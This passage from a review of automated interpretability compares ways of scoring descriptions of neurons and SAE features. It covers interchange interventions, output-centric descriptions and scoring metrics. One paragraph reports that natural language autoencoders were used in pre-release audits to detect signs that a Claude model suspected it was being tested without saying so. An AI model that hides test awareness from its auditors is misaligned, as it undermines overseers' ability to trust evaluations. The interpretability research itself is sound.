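OpenAI accepted the criticism in its follow-up paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which acknowledges that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall" and that broad descriptions can create an illusion of interpretability. Bills and colleagues had warned from the start that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they only describe a correlation.

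The score is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to predict activations on ordinary text, where a mistake about "2001" hardly matters if the string appears in one excerpt in a thousand. The audit's precision is too harsh for that purpose because it gives a rare string the same weight as a common one. But people who want descriptions for safety work usually care about rare cases, so a test that samples from the description is a better guide for them.

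### Interchange interventions and how to score them

The intervention test uses interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's value on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source). To score these swaps, the team fills a template such as "The year after Y is" with many years and pairs the prompts at random. If the base year is 2023 and the source year is 2000, a swap succeeds when the model's answer changes from "2024" to "2001".

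The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the answer after the swap matches the answer to the source prompt. For a set of pairs $P$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z_s}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $z_s$ is the neuron's value on the source and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. An answer that is neither "2001" nor "2024" also counts as 0. It would mean that the neuron affects the task somehow, but not that it holds the year.

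The measure depends only on the model's top answer, so a neuron that raised the probability of "2001" from 1% to 20% without making it the top answer would score zero. It can also overstate a neuron's effect. In a task with two possible answers, such as "he" or "she", a randomly paired base and source will often share an answer, and a swap that does nothing then counts as a success. The accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline.

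### Choosing neurons by description, by correlation and at random

The year task was an illustration. For the test itself, Huang and colleagues picked six common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 descriptions (27% of the total), and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year is before or after another |
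| Verbs | 9% | put a verb in the past tense; tell verbs that take an object from those that don't |
| Locations | 4% | name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choose "he" or "she"; name a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | put a verb in the past tense; name the next day |
| Plural nouns | 0.1% | make a verb agree with a noun; choose the right pronoun |

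Each task has 256 random pairs and at least 30 strings to fill its template. In the first 24 layers, the team swapped activations at the tokens that express the concept. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, where the information needed for the answer has accumulated.

They swapped many neurons at once, taking the top $K$ percent of each of three rankings for seven values of $K$ between 1 and 100. The first ranking used GPT-4's descriptions and started with the neurons that GPT-4 most confidently linked to the concept. The second was random. The third ordered neurons by how well their activations correlate with the concept, so neurons that fire on the relevant tokens and not on others came first.

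Neurons chosen by correlation had far larger effects than those chosen from GPT-4's descriptions. GPT-4's choices did about as well as random ones on every task except numbers, where they beat random ones but were still far behind correlation. Huang and colleagues conclude that using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as picking neurons at random.

Swapping every neuron in a layer changed the answers on all the tasks, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the team saw an effect only when they swapped several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the concept, about 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

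The comparison with correlation is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues computed the correlations on the test inputs, so that ranking used direct information about the test tokens, while GPT-4 had described the neurons months earlier from other text. The correlation ranking mainly shows that GPT-2 XL has neurons that matter to these tasks, and that their activations are enough to find them.

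The rare concepts also make a weak test. Only 0.1% of the descriptions mention plurals, or about six neurons per layer if spread evenly, while the smallest group the team swapped was 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons. Nearly all the neurons in GPT-4's ranking for plurals therefore had descriptions about something else, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random ones. Numbers are the most common of the six concepts, with roughly 830 neurons per layer, so the one success may be partly because enough neurons had matching descriptions to produce an effect. Verbs are nearly as common, though, and GPT-4's choices had no clear advantage there.

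### How far the negative result reaches

The audit covers one small model, and Huang and colleagues write that their results don't extend directly to newer architectures. They also chose the concepts and tasks by hand. A neuron that GPT-4 described as "numerical values" might help GPT-2 XL close a bracket or format a list, and the tasks of converting units and comparing years wouldn't reveal that.

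The finding that no single neuron had an effect is also hard to interpret. If fifty neurons carry the same information, swapping one leaves the other forty-nine unchanged, and the model's answer will stay the same. The swapped neuron could still be doing what its description implies while contributing only a small part of the effect. A measure of small changes in probability might detect that contribution, but IIA can't.

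GPT-4's descriptions may never have been claims about effects. GPT-4 saw only which tokens a neuron fires on, and OpenAI acknowledged that the method leaves out downstream effects. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that observing activations supports claims about association, but that claims about what an edit will do require an intervention. On this view, the intervention test refuted the common reading of the descriptions as claims about effects more than it refuted the descriptions themselves. The result still matters because anyone who changes a neuron based on its description is reading it that way.

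Work on other networks has found the same gap. *CRANE* (2026), which studies neurons in multilingual models that fire mostly on one language, cites earlier evidence that intervening on such neurons doesn't necessarily impair the model's ability in that language.

### Interchange tests and neuron circuits in Llama

Four of the five people behind the audit studied a larger model the next year. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied interchange interventions to Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The paper tested whether a method can locate one fact about a thing separately from other facts about it, and did not test written descriptions.

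For example, the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The experimenter replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds the continent with the value it has for Tokyo. The model should then complete the sentence with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

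Replacing the whole activation vector scored about 40%, because it changes everything. Two other methods were both trained to change one fact while preserving the rest. One can select only individual entries of the activation vector, and scored about 54%. The other can use directions that mix many entries, and scored 60% on unseen entities and 66% on unseen prompts. Facts in Llama2-7B therefore seem to follow mixed directions more closely than single entries, which supports the audit's doubts about individual neurons.

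However, the entries in that test come from the running total passed from layer to layer, so they aren't neurons in the audit's sense. Each layer mixes its neurons together before adding its output to this total. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured neurons in Llama 3.1 8B before this mixing and got a more favourable result. Zhengxuan Wu worked on this study, the audit and RAVEL.

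Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that could produce subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the top of the ranking on 40 new pairs. To test a group $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

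$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons in question set to their averages. A value of 1 means the group alone restores the full preference for the right form.

About 200 neurons came close to 1, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost the entire preference. The model has more than 450,000 neurons, although the team's count of 200 treats the same neuron at two places in a sentence as two. Groups chosen from the mixed outputs had to be about 100 times larger. In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that a city is in. The team found small sets of neurons that carry the intermediate step from city to state, and changed the model's answer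 by adjusting them.

This weakens the case against neurons, at least in groups. It isn't evidence for the descriptions, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on the task, not by their descriptions. It also agrees with the audit that a grammatical rule takes a group of neurons. GPT-2 XL needed many more of them, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because the audit ranked neurons by when they fire and had to change the answer, while the Llama study ranked them by their effect and only had to preserve it.

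### Whether to blame the describer, the neuron or the language

Huang and colleagues lean towards attributing the failures to the neuron and the use of natural language, but by their own results the describer is responsible for a larger share.

Several errors in GPT-4's descriptions were detectable. "Days of the week" omits a condition that appears in the text next to the firing word, and testing the word "major" shows that "small or minor changes" is wrong. GPT-4 had little chance to notice either error because it had read only five excerpts per neuron, all chosen because the neuron fired strongly. In the intervention test, selecting neurons by a simple correlation found ones that mattered to the tasks, while selecting them by GPT-4's descriptions did not.

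Most of the low recall probably comes from using single neurons as the unit of description, since most of the extra firings were for unrelated concepts. Even a perfect describer would be limited because a single neuron rarely determines the model's behavior on its own.

Huang and colleagues also object to using ordinary language for descriptions at all. They argue that vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context make it flexible, and that people cope with these by asking each other what they meant, which nobody can do with a finished description. For example, "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean every word that begins with those letters, or every English prefix of negation, including "un" and "non". Descriptions could be restricted to a precise subset of English, but readers would need training to understand it, and in that case, the team argues, a programming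 language would be better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many plausible stories can be made to fit any behaviour after the fact, so explanations in words are especially open to false positives.

These are good reasons for care, but ambiguity can explain little of the 0.56, because Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences before computing it. The remaining errors are mostly cases where the meaning was clear and the prediction was wrong.

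Later work has also looked for alternatives to English descriptions. In 2024 OpenAI tried short word sequences with gaps, which can express much less than a sentence, but a program can check their precision with little compute. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small formal language for descriptions, citing the audit as one of their reasons. Its symbols for exact strings, all forms of a word and categories of meaning can be combined in sequence, as alternatives or within a context. In this language, a better description of the "days of the week" neuron might be `[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])`, which makes clear that "on" is required.

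The team had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 SAE features from each layer of two small models, both in this language and in English. The formal descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for two standard English methods, and were more consistent across features that behave alike. They were about as accurate as the English ones, though the statistical evidence for this was consistent on only one of the measures.

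Using a formal language did not clearly raise accuracy, so vague wording probably wasn't causing most of the errors. The describer still has to infer the rule from top-activating examples, and it can write a wrong rule in a formal language just as easily. The formal language is also still somewhat vague, because someone has to decide what counts as an "internet platform".

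## Newer descriptions of features and activations: do they predict effects?

The GPT-2 XL audit tested GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons. Researchers now mostly describe SAE features, and some describers test their own hypotheses before answering. Descriptions have become much more accurate about when a unit fires, but have improved less on how it affects the model's output. The clearest gains on effects came from giving the describer evidence about them.

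### Why a feature's inputs and its effect can differ

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs in which each feature has two separate sets of weights. The first determines when the feature fires. The second is the direction the feature contributes, which experimenters also add when steering (turning the feature up while the model writes). Top-activating examples are direct evidence about the first set only. Training links the two sets, because a feature has to fire when its direction helps rebuild the model's activations, but later layers may respond to that direction by producing words that never appeared in the text that activated the feature.

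Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". "Competition in business" would correctly describe the feature's inputs but would not predict the effect of steering with it.

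Sometimes a feature's effect is also much easier to describe than the inputs that activate it, as with the feature that promotes gendered pronouns. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found another such feature, which makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. Its input-based description scored 0.6 on a yes-or-no test where guessing gives about 0.5.

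### A test for inputs and a test for outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model reads only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any token, and the description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five. Any margin is enough, so a description that is too broad can pass even if only one of the first five sentences activates the feature.

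The output test uses steering.

1. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens while the experimenters hold the feature at a high value. They do this at four strengths, which gives 12 short texts.
2. They repeat this with two other features chosen at random.
3. A judge model reads the description and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that fits.

Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The experimenters adjust how strongly they push each feature so that each shifts the model's next-word probabilities by about the same amount, since pushing a feature too hard makes the model produce nonsense. As with FIND's three-way choice, a vague description can pass if the two random features are about something else.

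### What evidence about effects adds

The usual describer reads top-activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two cheap sources of evidence about effects. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The describer, GPT-4o mini, sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Computing these scores takes a single matrix multiplication and no text. Token change is closer to an experiment, because the team runs 32 random passages with and without the feature turned up and shows the describer which tokens' scores changed most.

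The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, input first and output second. "Running total" means SAE features of the activations passed from layer to layer, and "layer output" means SAE features of what one layer's neurons add to those activations. The 95% intervals are plus or minus one to three percentage points.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2 2B, running total | Gemma-2 2B, layer output | Llama 3.1 8B, running total | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, single neurons |
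|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| Token change | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, pooled in one prompt | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three descriptions joined | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Single neurons are the closest match to the GPT-2 XL audit. Their descriptions, written from activating text, passed the input test 86% of the time but the output test only 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 86% overstates the quality of the descriptions, because a neuron activates somewhat on almost any text, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. An irrelevant description of an SAE feature would usually fail, because the feature is inactive on most text and two averages of zero count as a failure.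 Transluce, a research lab, uses a more careful pipeline that generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. This raised the input pass rate to 90% but the output pass rate only to 39%.

Descriptions of SAE features of the running total did better on outputs, and for Llama the gap was reversed, with descriptions doing better on outputs than on inputs. In 70% of cases, sentences written from a Llama description did not activate the feature more than neutral sentences did, yet the judge matched the description to the steered text 72% of the time. The descriptions probably had the right general topic, which is enough to choose among three sets of texts, but missed the more specific content that activates the feature.

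In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, both effect-based methods, vocabulary projection and token change, scored two to nine points higher than activating text on three of the four feature sets. On the fourth, the Llama features, vocabulary projection scored eight points lower than activating text, and token change tied with it. This contradicts their statement that effect-based descriptions beat input-based ones on this test for every model and type of feature.

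Combining the evidence helped most for Gemma's running total, where pooling all three sources raised the input score ten points above the best single source, and joining the three descriptions raised the output score by about as much. For the Llama neurons, vocabulary projection alone did best on outputs, and combining added nothing. Even the 67% for Gemma falls to about half if we correct for guessing as we did for FIND. Some of the remaining failures may not be due to the describer, since turning up one neuron or feature may have no recognisable effect on 25 tokens of text.

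The team also compared the two kinds of description for 100 Gemma features, all cases where both descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 the descriptions were similar. In 23 the effect was a broader version of the inputs, and in another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together. In the other 13 they had no clear relation. One feature fired on "notable locations, organizations, or events" and promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. So even when both descriptions did well, knowing what a feature fires on was often not enough to know what it promotes.

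Effect-based descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never fire on any text in the dataset and so have no top-activating examples. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of these features with up to 1,600 prompts each, built from the tokens and descriptions that the two effect-based methods supplied. They activated 62% of the dead features in the running total but only 9% of those in the layer output. In most successes the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens every text, and only 12% fired on a sentence written by a language model. The result shows that many "dead" features can fire, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions were right, because with that many prompts some could have worked by chance.

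### Describing features by the million

Input-based description is still the standard at scale, partly because it is cheap. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, and put the cost at $200 per million features. That looks low, because their estimates for scoring imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that price the excerpts alone would cost about $435, which is still a small sum for a million descriptions.

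Checking them costs far more. Paulo and colleagues replaced the simulation score with simpler questions. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, someone has marked certain tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right places. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, the estimated costs per 100,000 features were:

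| Score | Cost |
|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | $50 |
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 |

Running detection on a million features would therefore cost nearly $6,000, about thirty times the quoted cost of writing the descriptions. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer would cost about $2.2 million. Anyone with a limited budget will be tempted to describe every feature but check only a sample of the descriptions.

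Descriptions written from only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly were short and specific but missed much of what makes the feature fire weakly. Descriptions written from excerpts sampled across the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. The dataset also affects which features look dead. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on ten million tokens of one dataset, while only 1% never fired on another that was closer to the SAE's training text.

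To test effects, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is a description, $i$ is the text the model writes with the feature changed, and $g$ is the text it writes normally. The score is high if a second language model assigns the description a higher probability given the changed text than given the normal text. In one SAE at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, this score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their effects.

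This correlation doesn't tell us whether input-based descriptions predict effects, because Paulo and colleagues applied the intervention score to separate descriptions of the same features, written from the features' effects. The correlation does mean that discarding features with low fuzzing scores will remove some whose effects are clear.

### Describers that test their own hypotheses

Errors about inputs are easier to fix, because a describer can write a new sentence and see whether the feature fires. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets GPT-5 do this. It starts with ten top-activating excerpts and four hypotheses. Over several rounds, it writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, measures the activation, then keeps, rewrites or drops the hypothesis. It can accept more than one hypothesis if a feature responds to several things.

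Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatic descriptions. GPT-5 also wrote the Neuronpedia descriptions, in a single pass. The comparison measured *generative accuracy*, the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that reach at least half the feature's highest recorded activation. This is a stricter test than the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Averaged over three models and four layers of each, generative accuracy was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.59 for SAGE's. The simulation scores were closer, at 0.64 and 0.71, so the one-pass descriptions fit existing text nearly as well as SAGE's but were much worse for writing new text that activates the feature.

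The one-pass description of one feature in Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation from either, and concluded that the feature fires on "can't". The first description was too broad, the kind of error GPT-4 made on GPT-2 XL, and a couple of test sentences were enough to correct it.

SAGE's advantage is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Its loop of writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature is very close to the test itself. Its descriptions also tend to quote the exact strings that worked, which makes it easy to write new sentences that activate the feature. Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, 120 in all. They never changed a feature to see how the model would respond, so their results don't show whether SAGE's descriptions predict effects.

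Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar loop with harder tests. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, and scores the hypothesis on seven measures. It then revises the hypothesis up to four times, targeting the lowest scores. In one case, the first description was about expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised versions added that the text had to be informal French.

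A refined description ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini was the describer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the improvement, because the original competes against up to four refined versions and a win for any of them counts. If a run produced all four and the five descriptions were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Claude figure also comes from only 60 features. The French example is real progress, but we can't tell from these win rates how typical it is.

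Their agent can also run a steering test, but the test is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking, so a hypothesis can rank first without anyone checking its effect.

### Training a describer on the feature's own activations

He and colleagues used the same feedback to train SAEExplainer, a language model that describes a feature without receiving any example text. Instead, the team adds the feature's direction to the model's own activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, scaled to match the activations already there. The model first learned the format from Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then wrote six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features, and another model wrote four texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activated the feature most became the good answer in a training pair, and a weaker candidate became the bad one. The team ran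 this training twice.

Their examples show that a plausible description can fail badly. Neuronpedia described one Gemma feature as coding syntax related to "web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML templates written from that description produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer described the same feature as references to the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from that description produced an activation of 135.5. The highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature was 80.6.

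In the other example, GPT-5 had described a Llama feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A test sentence full of such verbs again scored zero. According to SAEExplainer, the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles scored 12.4, against a recorded maximum of 3.0. GPT-5's mistake is understandable, since "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". The new sentences also scored above the recorded maximum, so "top-activating examples" are only the highest-scoring examples in the text that was run through the model.

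He and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failure, but it is common. Their main comparison used 300 unseen features from each of two layers in each of three models. The table averages the results across these six sets.

| Describer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 62% |
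| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% | 74% | 67% |

The first and third rows are the most informative. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5, a far stronger model, raised the input score by 13 points and the output score by three. If weak reasoning were the main obstacle to describing effects, the output score should have risen more. It seems more likely that the activating text contains little information about those effects.

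SAEExplainer gained about five points more on the output test, even though its training rewarded only firing. This may be because the direction it reads is the one the feature adds to the model. The gain is uncertain. The team tested for significance at one Llama layer, where SAEExplainer beat GPT-5 by six points on outputs, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12 (p = 0.058). At one layer of Gemma-2 27B, it scored 38% on the output test and GPT-5 scored 40%, where guessing would score 33%.

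Two further results suggest that training a describer on when features fire does little to help it describe their effects and may even hurt. When He and colleagues let the model choose from ten candidate descriptions instead of two, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They suggest that picking the description with the strongest activation narrows it. In a separate comparison of Gemma-2 9B layers, the input score stayed above 80% in the last third of the network while the output score kept dropping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that vocabulary projection described effects better in later layers, though in a smaller Gemma model. So late features probably do have describable effects that a describer trained on firing misses.

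He and colleagues also checked whether descriptions were too generic to tell features apart. They took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least alike and counted how often their descriptions were among the 10% most similar pairs of descriptions. Randomly assigned descriptions would give about 10%. Neuronpedia's default descriptions gave 16%, Claude's 7% and SAEExplainer's 4%. A few of these pairs may deserve similar descriptions, since opposite directions can concern the same subject, but Neuronpedia's worse-than-random result shows that many of its default descriptions are interchangeable.

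### Turning an activation directly into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, drop the fixed list of features and put a whole activation vector into words. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, a preprint by an independent researcher, summarises the method and its results. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a text $z$ about the vector $h$ on a given token. Another, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to produce the vector again. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce the error

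$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can bring up concepts that nobody thought to look for. By Munigety's account, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to three Claude models and recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. In audits before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used it to find signs that the model suspected a test without having written so.

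Munigety reports that the texts also contain confabulations, which are verifiably false claims about what the model had read, and that their rate did not fall with training. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than specific ones. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

The training objective may explain why the false claims persist. The loss penalises a wrong vector but not a wrong sentence. An invented detail doesn't affect the loss if the reconstructor ignores it, and it lowers the loss if the reconstructor has learned to use it as a hint about the vector. Suppose the model reads about a contract dispute in Ohio and the verbaliser writes "a lawsuit in Texas". The reconstructor may recover the vector well from "lawsuit" plus some American state, in which case training would do little to correct "Texas". The method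 is therefore least reliable for auditing particular facts, though fairly safe for identifying the theme.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the model uses what the text describes, as Munigety's own experiment with SAE features illustrates. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations at the end of such prompts and found fifteen features that respond strongly to particular names. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 from its usual 3.7. With all fifteen removed, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

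Among the name features, the most selective tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If that correlation covers the same fifteen features, its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the trend is suggestive at best, and the study covers only one small model on one task. Munigety also reworded the prompts and tried names that the SAE had not seen in training. The features' firing was more robust to these changes than their effects, which weakened substantially. Checking a description only against the text that activates a feature would have missed this weakening.

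## Checking the scores themselves on neurons with a known concept

Researchers trust a description because it scored well, but they score descriptions in different ways. Some correlate simulated activations with real ones, some compute F1, and others write new sentences from the description and count how many make the unit fire. Two of these scores can rank the same pair of descriptions in opposite orders. Before relying on a score, we should check that it is lower for worse descriptions. Researchers can test this on neurons whose concept they already know, and on untrained networks.

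### A "pets" neuron and four descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that nearly all published scores compare the same two lists. One list, $a$, holds the neuron's activation on each test input. The other, $c$, records whether the described concept is present in each input, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or a language model. They fitted 19 earlier studies into this framework, which they call NeuronEval.

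Their example has six images, in the order dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. The neuron fires on pets, so $a = [1,1,1,0,0,0]$. The description "pet" gives the same list. "Animal" gives $[1,1,1,1,1,1]$, which is too broad, and "dog" gives $[1,0,1,0,0,0]$, which is too narrow. Recall and precision, as in the GPT-2 XL audit, divide the overlap between the lists by $|a|$ and by $|c|$, the number of images in each. A third common score, intersection over union (IoU), is the share of images in either list that are in both:

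$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{a \cdot c}{|a| + |c| - a \cdot c}$$

The overlap is $a \cdot c$. For "dog", the overlap is 2, so recall is 2/3, precision is 2/2 and IoU is 2/(3+2−2). For "animal", the overlap is 3, so recall is 3/3, precision is 3/6 and IoU is 3/(3+6−3).

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
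| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 each give the correct description, "pet", the highest score. F1 is 0.67 for "animal" and 0.8 for "dog".

This matters because many studies measure only one side. Perhaps the most common test of a neuron description is to show people the top-activating images and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this is the same as measuring recall. The description "animal" would get a perfect score, since every image that activates the neuron shows an animal.

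### Deleting labels and adding them

To compare scores on many neurons, the team turned the example into two tests. Both start from a neuron and its correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, to imitate an overly narrow description. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until the concept covers about twice as many inputs, to imitate an overly broad one.

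The score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues count any fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on idealised neurons that match their concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version.

The table shows how often the main scores fell on real neurons.

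| Score | Labels missing | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 64% | 49% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
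| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |

AUC and AUPRC both measure how well one list ranks the inputs that the other marks as positive. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is designed for cases where positives are rare. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. Of the 18 scores the team tested, only the last five in the table passed.

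Most failures happen because the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly ten of 100,000 images, all of them pets. A description that wrongly covers ten more images is still correct on 99.99% of all images, so accuracy falls by 0.0001, too little to count. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation from 1 to 0.71. If the description instead covers only five of the ten pets, the neuron's average activation on those five is still 1, and the five missed pets barely raise its average on the other 99,995 images. The mean activation difference therefore falls only from 1 to 0.99995, while IoU again falls to 0.5. On concepts that cover more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test on the idealised neurons. The problem is worst for SAE features, because training pushes them to fire rarely.

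The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different samples. Correlation passes both tests when every input is equally likely to be selected, but fails when half the sample comes from the highest activations, because added labels seldom land in the small random half. Bills and colleagues' simulation score is a correlation over a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues think this failure explains why GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons did so poorly when Huang and colleagues audited them.

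With uniform sampling, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 will not fire at all in most samples, and a larger sample needs more labels from a language model. Cunningham and colleagues rescored their descriptions on random fragments alone and warned that this probably underrates SAE features compared with the baselines, because SAE features are less likely to fire on any given fragment.

The result for the mean activation difference matters for several results on planted functions and features, because SASC's explanation score and MAIA's activation test are close variants of it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any test that generates new inputs from the description can only use scores that favour narrow descriptions. Such a test has no list of the other inputs that the description should cover, so SASC can give "tennis" a high score for a module that responds to all sports.

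SAGE and SAEExplainer made their largest gains on a test of this kind, which measures the share of new sentences that activate the feature. Some of those gains may therefore come from narrower descriptions rather than more accurate ones. That would fit with SAEExplainer's output score, which fell when it chose among more candidates.

### Which scores pick out the right concept

The two tests use artificial errors, so the team also checked whether each score is higher for correct descriptions than for wrong ones. They used neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Training forces each final-layer neuron to fire on one class, so the class name is its correct description. The team scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the wrong ones. This measure is 1 for perfect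 separation and about 0 for random scores.

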